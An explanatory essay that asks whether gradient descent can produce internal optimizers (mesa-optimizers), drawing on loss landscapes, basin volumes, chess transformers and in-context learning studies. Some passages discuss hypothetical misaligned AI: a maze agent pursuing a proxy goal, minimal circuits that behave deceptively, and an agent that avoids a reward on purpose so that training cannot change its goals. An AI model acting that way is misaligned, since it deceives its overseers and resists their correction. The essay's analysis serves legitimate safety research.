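# Can gradient descent find models that are themselves optimizers?

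## What the question is and what an internal optimizer is

Gradient descent is the standard method for training a neural network. It changes the numbers inside the network in many small steps, each meant to slightly lower the network's error on its training examples. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and a measure of error, but gradient descent determines how the finished network works.

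A network trained in this way may only apply learned rules. One that sorts photographs, for instance, turns pixels into a label without comparing alternatives. But a network could also generate several answers or plans, estimate how good each one is, and pick the best. Such a network would be an optimizer produced by another optimizer. The question is whether a process as simple as gradient descent can find one.

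The question comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave two reasons to worry about networks that are themselves optimizers. Such a network might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and the search might optimize for something other than what training rewarded. The paper illustrates the second problem with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things score the same in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. If training could never produce an internal optimizer, neither worry would apply, at least in the form the paper gave.

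### Weights, loss and a gradient step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the formula does on the training examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed the same. A gradient step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves it further where the slope is steeper.

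Gradient descent can be shown with a model that has two weights, w and b, and predicts y as w × x + b. Its one training example is x = 2, with the right answer 7. If both weights start at 1, the prediction is 3, which is 4 too low, and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope of the loss for w is 2 × (3 − 7) × 2 = −16, and for b it is 2 × (3 − 7) = −8. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and b by 0.4 to 1.4. The new prediction is 1.8 × 2 + 1.4 = 5, and the loss drops to 4. A second step brings the prediction to 6 and the loss to 1.

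The procedure did not require knowing the right weights in advance. *Mesa optimization explain it like I'm 10 edition* likewise explains that in real training, it is much easier to work out which way the weights should move than what they should be from scratch.

If training continues, the weights settle at w = 2.6 and b = 1.8, which gives exactly 7. So would w = 3 and b = 1, or w = 0 and b = 7. Training from w = 0 and b = 0 would have ended at w = 2.8 and b = 1.4 instead. The starting point determines which of many perfect solutions training finds. These solutions all have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the outputs. The same holds for a large network, where search can lower the loss only by making the outputs better.

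In real training, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the weights follow an irregular path. Variants such as Adam scale the step separately for each weight. In every variant, the process that adjusts the weights is called the base optimizer.

### Valleys, ridges and basins

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each point on the map is a possible setting of the weights and the height at that point is the loss. They call this the loss landscape. With only one weight, the map is a line and the landscape is a curve above it.

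Suppose that the one weight can take any value from 0 to 10. The loss is 5 when the weight is 0, falls slowly to 1 at 3, then climbs to 4 at 7. It then drops sharply to 0.1 at 7.2 and returns to 4 at 7.4. After that, it falls gradually to 2 at 9 and rises again towards 10.

The bottom of the cleft is the global optimum, the lowest loss that any setting of the weight can give. The points at 3 and 9 are local optima because every small move away from them raises the loss, even though the loss is lower elsewhere. The high ground between 3 and the cleft is a barrier. To cross it, a model at 3 would have to get worse for a long stretch before it got better, which plain gradient descent with small steps does not do.

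A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. The basin of the valley at 3 runs from 0 to 7, and the cleft's basin runs from 7 to 7.4. A starting weight chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 10 will land in the cleft's basin 4% of the time. These boundaries assume small, steady steps. A large step can jump over the cleft, and the noise in SGD can carry a model across a low ridge, so the basin depends on the training method as well as the loss landscape.

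The basin is easily confused with local volume, the share of weight space around a trained model in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. A solution can have a large basin and a tiny local volume, like a funnel with a wide mouth and a narrow spout. Measuring how far a finished model tolerates small changes to its weights therefore gives some information about its local volume but none about the size of its basin.

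The one-weight picture is also misleading because with a single weight there is no way around a ridge in the loss. A network with billions of weights can change in billions of directions, so a ridge that blocks one direction may leave another open. Only theory and experiments on actual networks can show how often that happens.

### What counts as an internal optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A learning algorithm meets this definition because it searches through possible weights, and a planning algorithm meets it too. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers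 either, because the optimization happens during training and not when they run.

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that meets the definition a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that mesa is a Greek prefix that serves as the opposite of meta, so a mesa-optimizer is one level below the optimizer that made it. "Internal optimizer" is a plainer term for the same thing. Its opposite is a heuristic model, which maps inputs to outputs by learned rules and doesn't compare options when it runs. The internal optimizer is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside the network.

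The 2019 paper uses TreeQN as a concrete example. TreeQN learns to act by trial and error, and it looks ahead through a tree of predicted future states before it rates an action. Its designers built in the tree search. The open question is whether a more general network could learn such a procedure by itself.

The definition depends on how a network works internally, so performing well cannot show that a network meets it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, normally pairs a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that tries out many continuations of the game. Without the tree search, the network still plays very well, with an Elo rating of 3,055. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, leaves open whether the network simulates moves internally or has rules of thumb good enough to approximate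 the results of a search. Hubinger and colleagues had already acknowledged that the field had no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that the limited ability to interpret a network's internals made it hard to tell whether a given model was one.

Hubinger and colleagues present humans as the model case of an internal optimizer, because evolution, itself a kind of optimizer, produced brains that pursue goals by their own search. Yet according to the forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, humans "are clearly not mesa optimizers" under the 2019 definition, because most of the optimizing that people do is implicit. This objection seems hasty, since someone working out how to get out of debt does compare plans against an aim, and the definition doesn't require a system to do nothing else.

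The complaint is stronger when applied to failures that involve no search. A small feed-forward network, trained in a simple game with chests and keys, can learn to head for the nearest key. It then acts just as a system that wanted keys would, without comparing any plans. One commenter replying to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* therefore thought the term "mesa-optimization" too specific, because the practical worry is "malign generalisation", where a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its aim does not. Another guessed, with stated uncertainty, that all the most worrying models do search internally, at least to the extent that humans do.

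Later definitions were looser. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* defines a wider class, consequentialist models, which accomplish goals in the world whether or not they search internally. Internal optimizers are the members of that class that do search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and rejects a sharp line between optimizers and other models. It argues that the 2019 definition, taken literally, is too broad. Even an attention layer, a basic part of the transformers behind today's language models, might qualify, because it scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them. A clean search algorithm repeats one step many times, whereas a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, has a fixed number of layers. The essay therefore predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts. It compares this to a chess grandmaster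 with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of variations but whose instinct has been shaped by years of doing so. On this view, optimization is a matter of degree, and GPT-2 did a little of it, GPT-3 a little more, and GPT-4 more again.

One of the essay's predictions concerns the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The authors predict that a network trained on small versions of the problem will not rediscover either textbook method, recursion or dynamic programming, but will use heuristics that borrow parts of them. A commenter expected the opposite when the network has enough layers for the size of the problem, and one of the authors replied that such a finding would change their view quite a bit.

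The choice of definition affects whether gradient descent can find an optimizer. If search comes in degrees, and a little of it already helps a little, gradient descent can build it up step by step. If search is useless until most of its parts are in place, gradient descent may never start building it. The strict definition is still the fairer one for testing whether gradient descent can find optimizers, because a definition loose enough to include every capable network would make the answer yes by definition.

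### The doubt, and the condition behind it

Even if an internal optimizer is the global optimum of the loss landscape, meaning the best model the architecture allows, gradient descent might still be extremely unlikely to find it. The optimizer's basin of attraction might be tiny, with nearly all of the weight space leading to heuristic models instead. The basin might even be too small to exist in practice, because floating-point weights are too limited in precision to hold the solution steadily. Or a barrier of worse models might surround the optimizer on all sides. These doubts rest on the intuition that gradient descent, which uses only the slope at the current point, is too crude to find something as intricate as a working search algorithm.

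People who work on AI safety seldom conclude from this doubt that gradient descent can't find optimizers. They reply that engineers keep changing the training setup to get more capable models. But that reply would matter much less if the doubt were wrong about the loss landscape, and researchers can check the claims about the landscape.

Hubinger and colleagues had already made this point more carefully in 2019. They used the term "reachability" for how difficult it is for the base optimizer to find a given model. They observed that almost every training method in use is a form of local search, which improves a model through small changes. Such a method can miss an excellent model if poor ones surround it. For local search to produce an internal optimizer, the optimizer must score well and there must be a path to it through the space of models along which performance rises more or less steadily.

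The words "more or less" matter in that condition because the path may dip now and then if training can get out of shallow local optima. Hubinger and colleagues thought the size of the dip that training can tolerate is likely to be critical, because optimization algorithms are complicated, and a large part of one may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. They did not estimate how large that part is or claim either that the path exists or that it doesn't. Reachability, as they define it, is a matter of degree and depends on the training method, so one method may easily reach a model that another cannot.

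Their condition deals mainly with barriers, but the doubt also rests on the size of basins. A wide basin behind a high barrier is easy to start in but hard to enter from outside. The relevant measure of a basin's size is its share of the places where training actually starts. Engineers usually begin with small random weights, so a basin that takes up very little of the weight space could still catch many runs, and one that takes up a great deal of it could catch none.

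Taken apart, the doubt needs these claims:

1. Some internal optimizer scores best, or close to best, among the models that the architecture allows. If heuristic models score just as well, a failure to find optimizers needs no tiny basins or walls to explain it.
2. The basins of attraction of such optimizers are so small that training from an ordinary start almost never ends in one.
3. Barriers block the way, so that every route from an ordinary start to an optimizer runs through models too much worse for the base optimizer to cross.
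4. Limited precision loses these optimizers, because rounding the weights to the numbers that a computer can store destroys the search.
5. Nobody changes the setup. The architecture, the training data and the training method stay as they are when the first attempts fail.

A tiny basin, a barrier or a rounding problem would each keep a given training setup from reaching its best model, so the doubt still stands if any two of them are ruled out. But it fails without the fifth claim, which is about the engineers, because if they can change the setup, an obstacle in one loss landscape is little evidence about the next.

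## Whether an optimizer would be the best-scoring model

The doubt rests on the assumption that an internal optimizer would be the best-scoring model. The essay *The human's role in mesa optimization* describes the doubt in a footnote but doesn't argue for this assumption.

Whether an optimizer would score best depends on the task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so search adds nothing. They expect search to help in environments where a model keeps meeting new situations, and they use a small mathematical model to explain why.

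### When search pays for itself

In the model, optimization can happen at two times. Training can tune the network's rules in advance, or the network can later search for a good action in the situation it faces. Both kinds of optimization are measured in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so ten bits narrow 1,024 options to one.

Suppose that an environment contains N tasks, and each needs a completely different policy, meaning a way of choosing actions. Training has P bits of effort to spend. It costs f(x) of those bits to build a network that can do x bits of search when it runs. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning rules, but training has to spread them over all N tasks. Search doesn't have this problem because the network only searches on the task in front of it. The total optimization that each task receives is therefore

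(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total as large as possible. There are two limits on x. The cost f(x) can't exceed P, and the network can't search more than its computing power allows.

As an invented example, let P be 1000, let f(0) be 0, and let f(x) be 50 + 10x for any x above 0. The 50 covers the basic machinery that any search needs, and each bit of search adds another 10. Search uses up all of P at x = 95.

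With N = 5, a network that does no search gets 1000/5 = 200 bits per task. A network that does search gets (950 − 10x)/5 + x = 190 − x bits, which is always less than 200 and falls as x rises, so the network that uses only heuristics scores higher.

With N = 20, a network without search gets 50 bits per task, while one with search gets (950 − 10x)/20 + x, or 47.5 + x/2. At full search this reaches 95, nearly double the figure without search. But a little search is worse than none, because the basic machinery takes 2.5 bits of tuning away from every task, and the network doesn't make up for that until x reaches 5.

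In this example, the break-even point is x = 50/(N − 10) for any N above 10. With 11 tasks, a network needs more than 50 bits of search to beat pure rules. With 60 tasks, it needs more than 1 bit. More variety therefore makes search more valuable and shortens the range in which partial search scores worse than pure rules. The formula compares finished models, not successive steps of one training run, so this range isn't itself a barrier in the loss landscape. But it shows how the best-scoring model could be an optimizer while slightly less capable optimizers score worse than heuristics.

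The limit on computing power can reverse the result. If the network in the 20-task example can do only 4 bits of search, the best it can get by searching is 49.5, and pure heuristics again do better.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what should count as one task. The most important assumption is probably that every task needs its own policy. Almost every chess game reaches new positions, but a rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" helps in millions of them. When rules carry over like this, the effective N is much smaller than the number of situations.

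Some experiments support the idea that work can move between training and running. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports experiments on the board game Hex with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself. Computation during training and computation during play could substitute for each other according to a simple relationship. The paper's explanation is the same as in the toy model. Search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. But AlphaZero's tree search is hand-written, so training did not have to produce it, and the experiments give no information about f(x), the training work needed to learn to search.

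### Short programs and fast programs

A search procedure can also be much shorter than the policy it produces. Suppose a network has to output a path through a maze with 10,000 junctions. A list of the correct turns has 10,000 entries, but a program that finds a path through any maze takes a few lines. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions would select the program, even if the training data contained only that one maze. Hubinger and colleagues describe an optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out. This compression requires the task to have some structure, so it isn't possible for a classifier trained on random noise.

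It is less clear that gradient descent favours short descriptions in the relevant sense. Joe Carlsmith, discussing similar arguments about AI systems that scheme against their developers, says they are often vague about what "simplicity" is and how SGD selects for it. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. But a network with a billion weights keeps all of them even if its algorithm could be written with fewer. Other researchers use a different measure of simplicity, which is how much of the weight space produces a given behaviour.

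*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the compression argument by pointing out that description length ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it is useless on a list of 20 items because there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

Programmers like to keep programs short because it saves them time. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a computation whose size the engineers have already fixed. The essay's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation such a network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better rules. The author expects training to produce something like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

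The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes. These have few shortcuts to learn, so search uses few resources compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it. One commenter asked why a model had to be all search or no search, when it could learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. The author agreed that search is a matter of degree, but wouldn't call a model very search-like if it relied almost entirely on the heuristics.

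The essay offers no experiment, but its main point seems right for very large networks, which have plenty of room to store rules. The compression argument is stronger when a network is too small to store the rules its task would need. Hubinger and colleagues had also noted that a network with limited capacity has to get as much performance as it can from its weights.

Researchers have also debated, on more theoretical grounds, whether selecting only for efficiency would rule out optimizers. In *Open question*, a 2018 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and a daemon, in his sense, is a system that pursues its own goals and performs well only because doing so serves them. He suspected that it could not, because if a daemon uses complicated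 reasoning to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply predict well. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered a broader version as a speculative conjecture that no circuit of minimal size or minimal depth can be an internal optimizer.

Evan Hubinger argued the other way a few months later in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. His argument uses tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples". If there are only a few such tasks, the smallest circuit is probably a lookup table, which stores the answers. But the table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm is smaller. If all these tasks are combined into one, the smallest circuit for it contains a learning algorithm, which searches for a model that fits the examples. If that search ever finds a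 deceptive model, the smallest circuit will behave deceptively.

Commenters found that the formal proof shows less than this. One noted that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, and shows only that a set of tasks can be merged into one. The argument then depends on the premise that learning is the most efficient way to solve the tasks. Another commenter doubted that premise, because people learn when they don't know the right rules, and a circuit with the right rules built in would be faster. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. He thought it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent for a large enough set of such functions.

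The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail there but still expected good heuristics to score best. Nobody in the exchange proved or disproved the conjecture. The convex functions are a good reason to doubt that it holds for every task, though, because the main thing they have in common is that search works on them.

The conjecture also describes a pressure that ordinary training doesn't apply. A standard transformer runs all of its layers on every input, and training doesn't reward it for finishing early. The number of layers limits how much search the network can do, but within that limit, the only disadvantage of search is that it uses layers that could have computed something else.

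### Chess without explicit search

In 2019, chess was one of the main examples of a task that needs search. The best programs combined learned judgement with hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that if a plain network could learn to play well by trial and error, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how strong a chess network could become without explicit search during play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one machine. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest,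 with 270 million weights in 16 layers, takes a position and a move and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

In fast games on Lichess, the largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans. Memory alone can't explain this, since new games soon reach positions that weren't in the training data. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

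Their own tournament compares the systems on one scale:

| System | Explicit search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
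| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods. Adding tree search raised its rating by 440 points and AlphaZero's by 478. The transformer finished 412 points below the Stockfish version that supplied its training data. Larger models did better, but going from 136 million weights to 270 million added only 40 points.

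The transformer also had trouble finishing games. It sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When it is winning easily, several moves may score in the top range, and it can keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers added code for both problems. If the model gives each of its top five moves a win probability above 99% and Stockfish agrees, the program plays Stockfish's choice. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a system that occasionally played moves chosen by Stockfish, which uses search.

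These results show that a network can gain much of the benefit of search without running a search program during play. They don't show that chess is possible without any search, because Stockfish searched to produce the training data and the program around the network compares all the legal moves, though it doesn't look further ahead. The results also don't show what happens inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might carry out each step of a search in a successive layer. In smaller models with the total number of weights held fixed, the share of puzzles solved was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helps up to a point, but it would also help a model that builds complicated heuristics instead of searching.

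Later work strengthened networks that play without explicit search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed the training labels so that each also gives some credit to neighbouring ranges. This change, which Ruoss and his team adopted, closed the gap on puzzles between the largest transformer and AlphaZero with 400 simulations. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and the Leela team trained transformers to play well rather than to imitate an engine. Their models, designed specifically for chess, outplayed the earlier transformers of similar size and used less computation. One of them recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, and found the only move that kept the draw.

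The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 2026, on a scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. So in chess, a system that searches scores best if it can use extra computation during play. These ratings can't show whether the best possible 16-layer network would use its layers for search.

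### Why the global optimum matters less than it seems

Even if an optimizer has the lowest possible training loss, other models may match it. The loss depends only on outputs, so a lookup table that stores the right answer to every training example scores as well as a perfect planner. Their outputs can differ only on inputs that aren't in the training data.

A network can implement a lookup table only if the table fits in its weights. In the chess experiment, each label was one of 128 ranges, so storing the labels separately would take up to 7 bits each, or about 107 billion bits for the whole set. The network's 270 million weights, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 9 billion bits, so it had to find regularities. But when Ruoss and colleagues trained on just 10,000 games, models with 7 million weights or more began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

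Training may also stop well before it reaches the global optimum. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where the best possible predictor can be calculated exactly. Each task was a hidden list of 8 numbers. A small transformer saw up to 16 examples from a task, each with 8 inputs and an output. The output was the sum of each input times its corresponding hidden number, plus some noise. The transformer had to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples.

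The training data used a limited set of hidden lists of numbers. A method that memorises all of those lists and gives the most weight to the ones that fit the examples best would have the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the hidden numbers from the examples without using stored lists. It scores slightly worse on the training tasks but works on new ones.

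With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks its behaviour changed qualitatively. Beyond that threshold, more training data on the same tasks brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising method still had the lower loss. The network may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, which would fit the finding that larger networks needed more tasks before their behaviour changed in this way.

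*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between a method's loss and its complexity. Memorising becomes more complex with every additional task, while the general method's complexity stays the same. Across three kinds of task, the theory closely predicted transformers' outputs without using their weights. It also explains why, with a moderate number of tasks, a network first learns the general method and then, as training continues, replaces it with memorising. The time this takes grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so the model that engineers end up with depends partly on when they stop training.

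Neither method is clearly an internal optimizer in the strict sense. Ridge regression minimises an explicit error, but a direct formula gives the answer without comparing candidates. The experiments still show that training can find a general procedure that doesn't have the lowest loss. Training might therefore find an optimizer that isn't the global optimum, or miss one that is.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the rewards its own actions bring, training is even less certain to find the best-scoring model. Suppose an agent that has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point each gains access to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The best-scoring model would fetch the blueberry, but training can only reinforce actions the agent tries, so an agent that never enters the maze won't be rewarded for doing so. Some alignment researchers add that a sophisticated agent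 might stay out on purpose, because it could foresee that getting the blueberry would change what it wants.

Critics reply that an agent with that much foresight would also foresee the 100 points and go in. This assumes that the agent already chooses its actions by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. Critics also maintain that a better score is still a strong reason to expect training to favour one model over another. That is fair as a general expectation, but it doesn't apply to rewards the agent never encounters. The simple version of the problem requires no foresight, and engineers can reduce it by making the agent explore. Supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because each training example supplies the right answer whatever the model does.

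## How small basins are and whether size decides the outcome

A solution can take up a tiny share of all weight settings, which is its local volume, and still have an enormous basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which gradient descent reaches it. The claim that optimizers have tiny basins rests on the intuition that a working search procedure is intricate, so only a tiny share of weight settings could contain one. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that their basins are small.

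Suppose a model has 100 weights, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is the sum of their squares, so the best setting is zero for every weight. If the model behaves nearly the same as long as every weight is within 0.1 of zero, the local volume of this solution is 0.1^100 of the space, or 1 part in 10^100. The solution's basin is the whole space, because the loss slopes down towards zero from everywhere. With a step size of 0.25, each gradient descent step halves every weight, so four steps bring every weight within 0.1 of zero from any starting point. With a million weights, the local volume would be 1 part in 10^1,000,000, and training would still need only four steps.

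Real loss landscapes are far less regular than this bowl, and an optimizer's basin may be small. But the complexity of a search procedure is not by itself a reason to think its basin is small.

### How much weight space a trained network fills

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the local volumes of several networks. A network's local volume is the probability that random starting weights, drawn as they would be before training, land in the region around the trained weights where predictions stay nearly the same. They compare predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats (about 0.0144 bits). A weight setting counts as part of the region only if every point on the straight line between it and the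 trained weights stays below the cutoff.

The basic method for estimating a basin's volume is to pick many random directions and find the distance r along each at which the predictions reach the cutoff. Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of distance, so the method averages r^n over the directions and multiplies by a known constant. A refinement accounts for some starting weights being more likely than others.

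The basic estimate is almost always far too small. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, half of which can change by 1 unit before its behaviour changes and half by 100 units. If the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid, it has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. But a random direction changes both kinds of weight, and the sensitive ones make it reach the cutoff at a distance of about 1.4. A ball of that radius has about 10^849 times less volume than the ellipsoid. The estimate would be right if it averaged over enough directions, because a few rare directions run almost entirely along the tolerant weights and have an enormous r^n. However, a sample of a hundred or a thousand directions will almost never include one.

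Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find these directions from records that the Adam optimizer already keeps about each weight's past gradients. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, so when two versions of the method give different estimates, the higher one is almost certainly more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose still don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volumes.

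For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random sampling would land in the trained network's neighbourhood with probability about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They compare this to picking out one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. An error of a million orders of magnitude in the estimate would change the exponent by less than 1%.

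Pythia 31M is an ordinary model produced by ordinary training. It is weaker evidence than it seems that training is good at finding rare networks, because any particular outcome is rare when there are many possible outcomes. A shuffled deck of cards ends up in an order that had a chance of 1 in 8 × 10^67, but this doesn't show that shuffling is good at finding rare orders. Training also had to end somewhere, and countless other networks would have performed as well.

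A better test is how much of weight space all the acceptable networks fill together. Random labels make this easy to calculate. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) recounts an influential experiment in which SGD trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after the researchers had randomised the labels. Whatever a network predicts for the 50,000 training images, the chance that random labels match every prediction is 1 in 10^50,000. On average, then, the networks that fit the labels fill that fraction of weight space. Guessing weights at random would never find such a network, but SGD did, with only moderately more work than it needed for the true labels.

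A basin's small absolute size therefore doesn't stop gradient descent from reaching it. Training normally moves a model into smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. Scherlis and Belrose also found that Pythia's local volume shrank throughout training, quickly at first and then at a roughly exponential rate.

### Whether the larger solution wins

Training could still find a heuristic model instead of an optimizer if heuristic models fit the training data equally well and fill more of weight space. According to the volume hypothesis, which low-loss solution training finds depends largely on how much of weight space each one fills. Its supporters proposed it to explain why trained networks usually generalise to new examples. Large networks can fit their training data in many ways that fail on new data, and on this hypothesis training avoids those solutions because they fill much less space.

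*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called Guess and Check. A program draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and checks the network on the training examples. If the network gets any of them wrong, the program discards it and draws again. The method uses no gradients, so it picks among the solutions that fit purely in proportion to their volume.

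The networks had more than 10,000 weights and used 2 to 32 training examples to learn to distinguish two classes of images. A network of this size can get every training example right and all 10,000 test examples wrong. The guessed networks still reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD-trained networks, but only when the networks compared had similar training losses after adjusting for the scale of the weights. A talk about the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, acknowledges that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most guessed networks have higher losses.

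Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that SGD practically stops once its predictions are right if the starting weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Such weights are unusually large and produce very confident predictions, so when the predictions are right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check did not improve. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not Guess and Check.

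They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training example correctly, but often only narrowly, so SGD could still reduce the loss. SGD almost always improved their test accuracy, and the final networks were about as good as those from ordinary starts, so the starting point mattered little in this task. SGD reliably reached solutions that are rare among those that fit the data, which is the opposite of what the volume hypothesis predicts.

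Mingard and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion with a different design. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if they labelled all the test examples identically. They then measured how often SGD arrived at each function, which they describe as a measure of the size of the function's basin of attraction. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same function. This second frequency is the function's share of the volume, or in Bayesian terms its posterior probability.

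The two numbers correlated well across several network types, datasets and variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the small group with high probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size.

This is the most direct evidence that volume predicts the size of a basin, but it has two limits that matter for internal optimizers. First, the Bayesian probabilities come from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Second, the experiment treats a function as a pattern of labels on the test examples, so a network that searches and a network that applies rules would count as the same function if they labelled those examples alike. The experiment therefore can't show which of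 the two SGD finds more often.

### How the amount of data changes the contest

The results may conflict partly because the training sets differed in size. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, because random guessing takes too long with more. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets and a method from molecular physics. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume generalised about as well as SGD's solutions or better, although in one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

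Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A program explored the possible weight settings by changing a few weights at a time, rather than guessing whole settings at random. It kept a running estimate of how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy, and was more likely to move towards combinations it estimated to be rare. The estimates settle once the program has spent about equal time on every combination. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

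So volume seems to be a better guide when there is more data, at least up to 600 images and in networks with two-valued weights. Architecture matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, Guess and Check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. In Peleg and Hein's earlier experiments on images, greater depth made generalisation worse.

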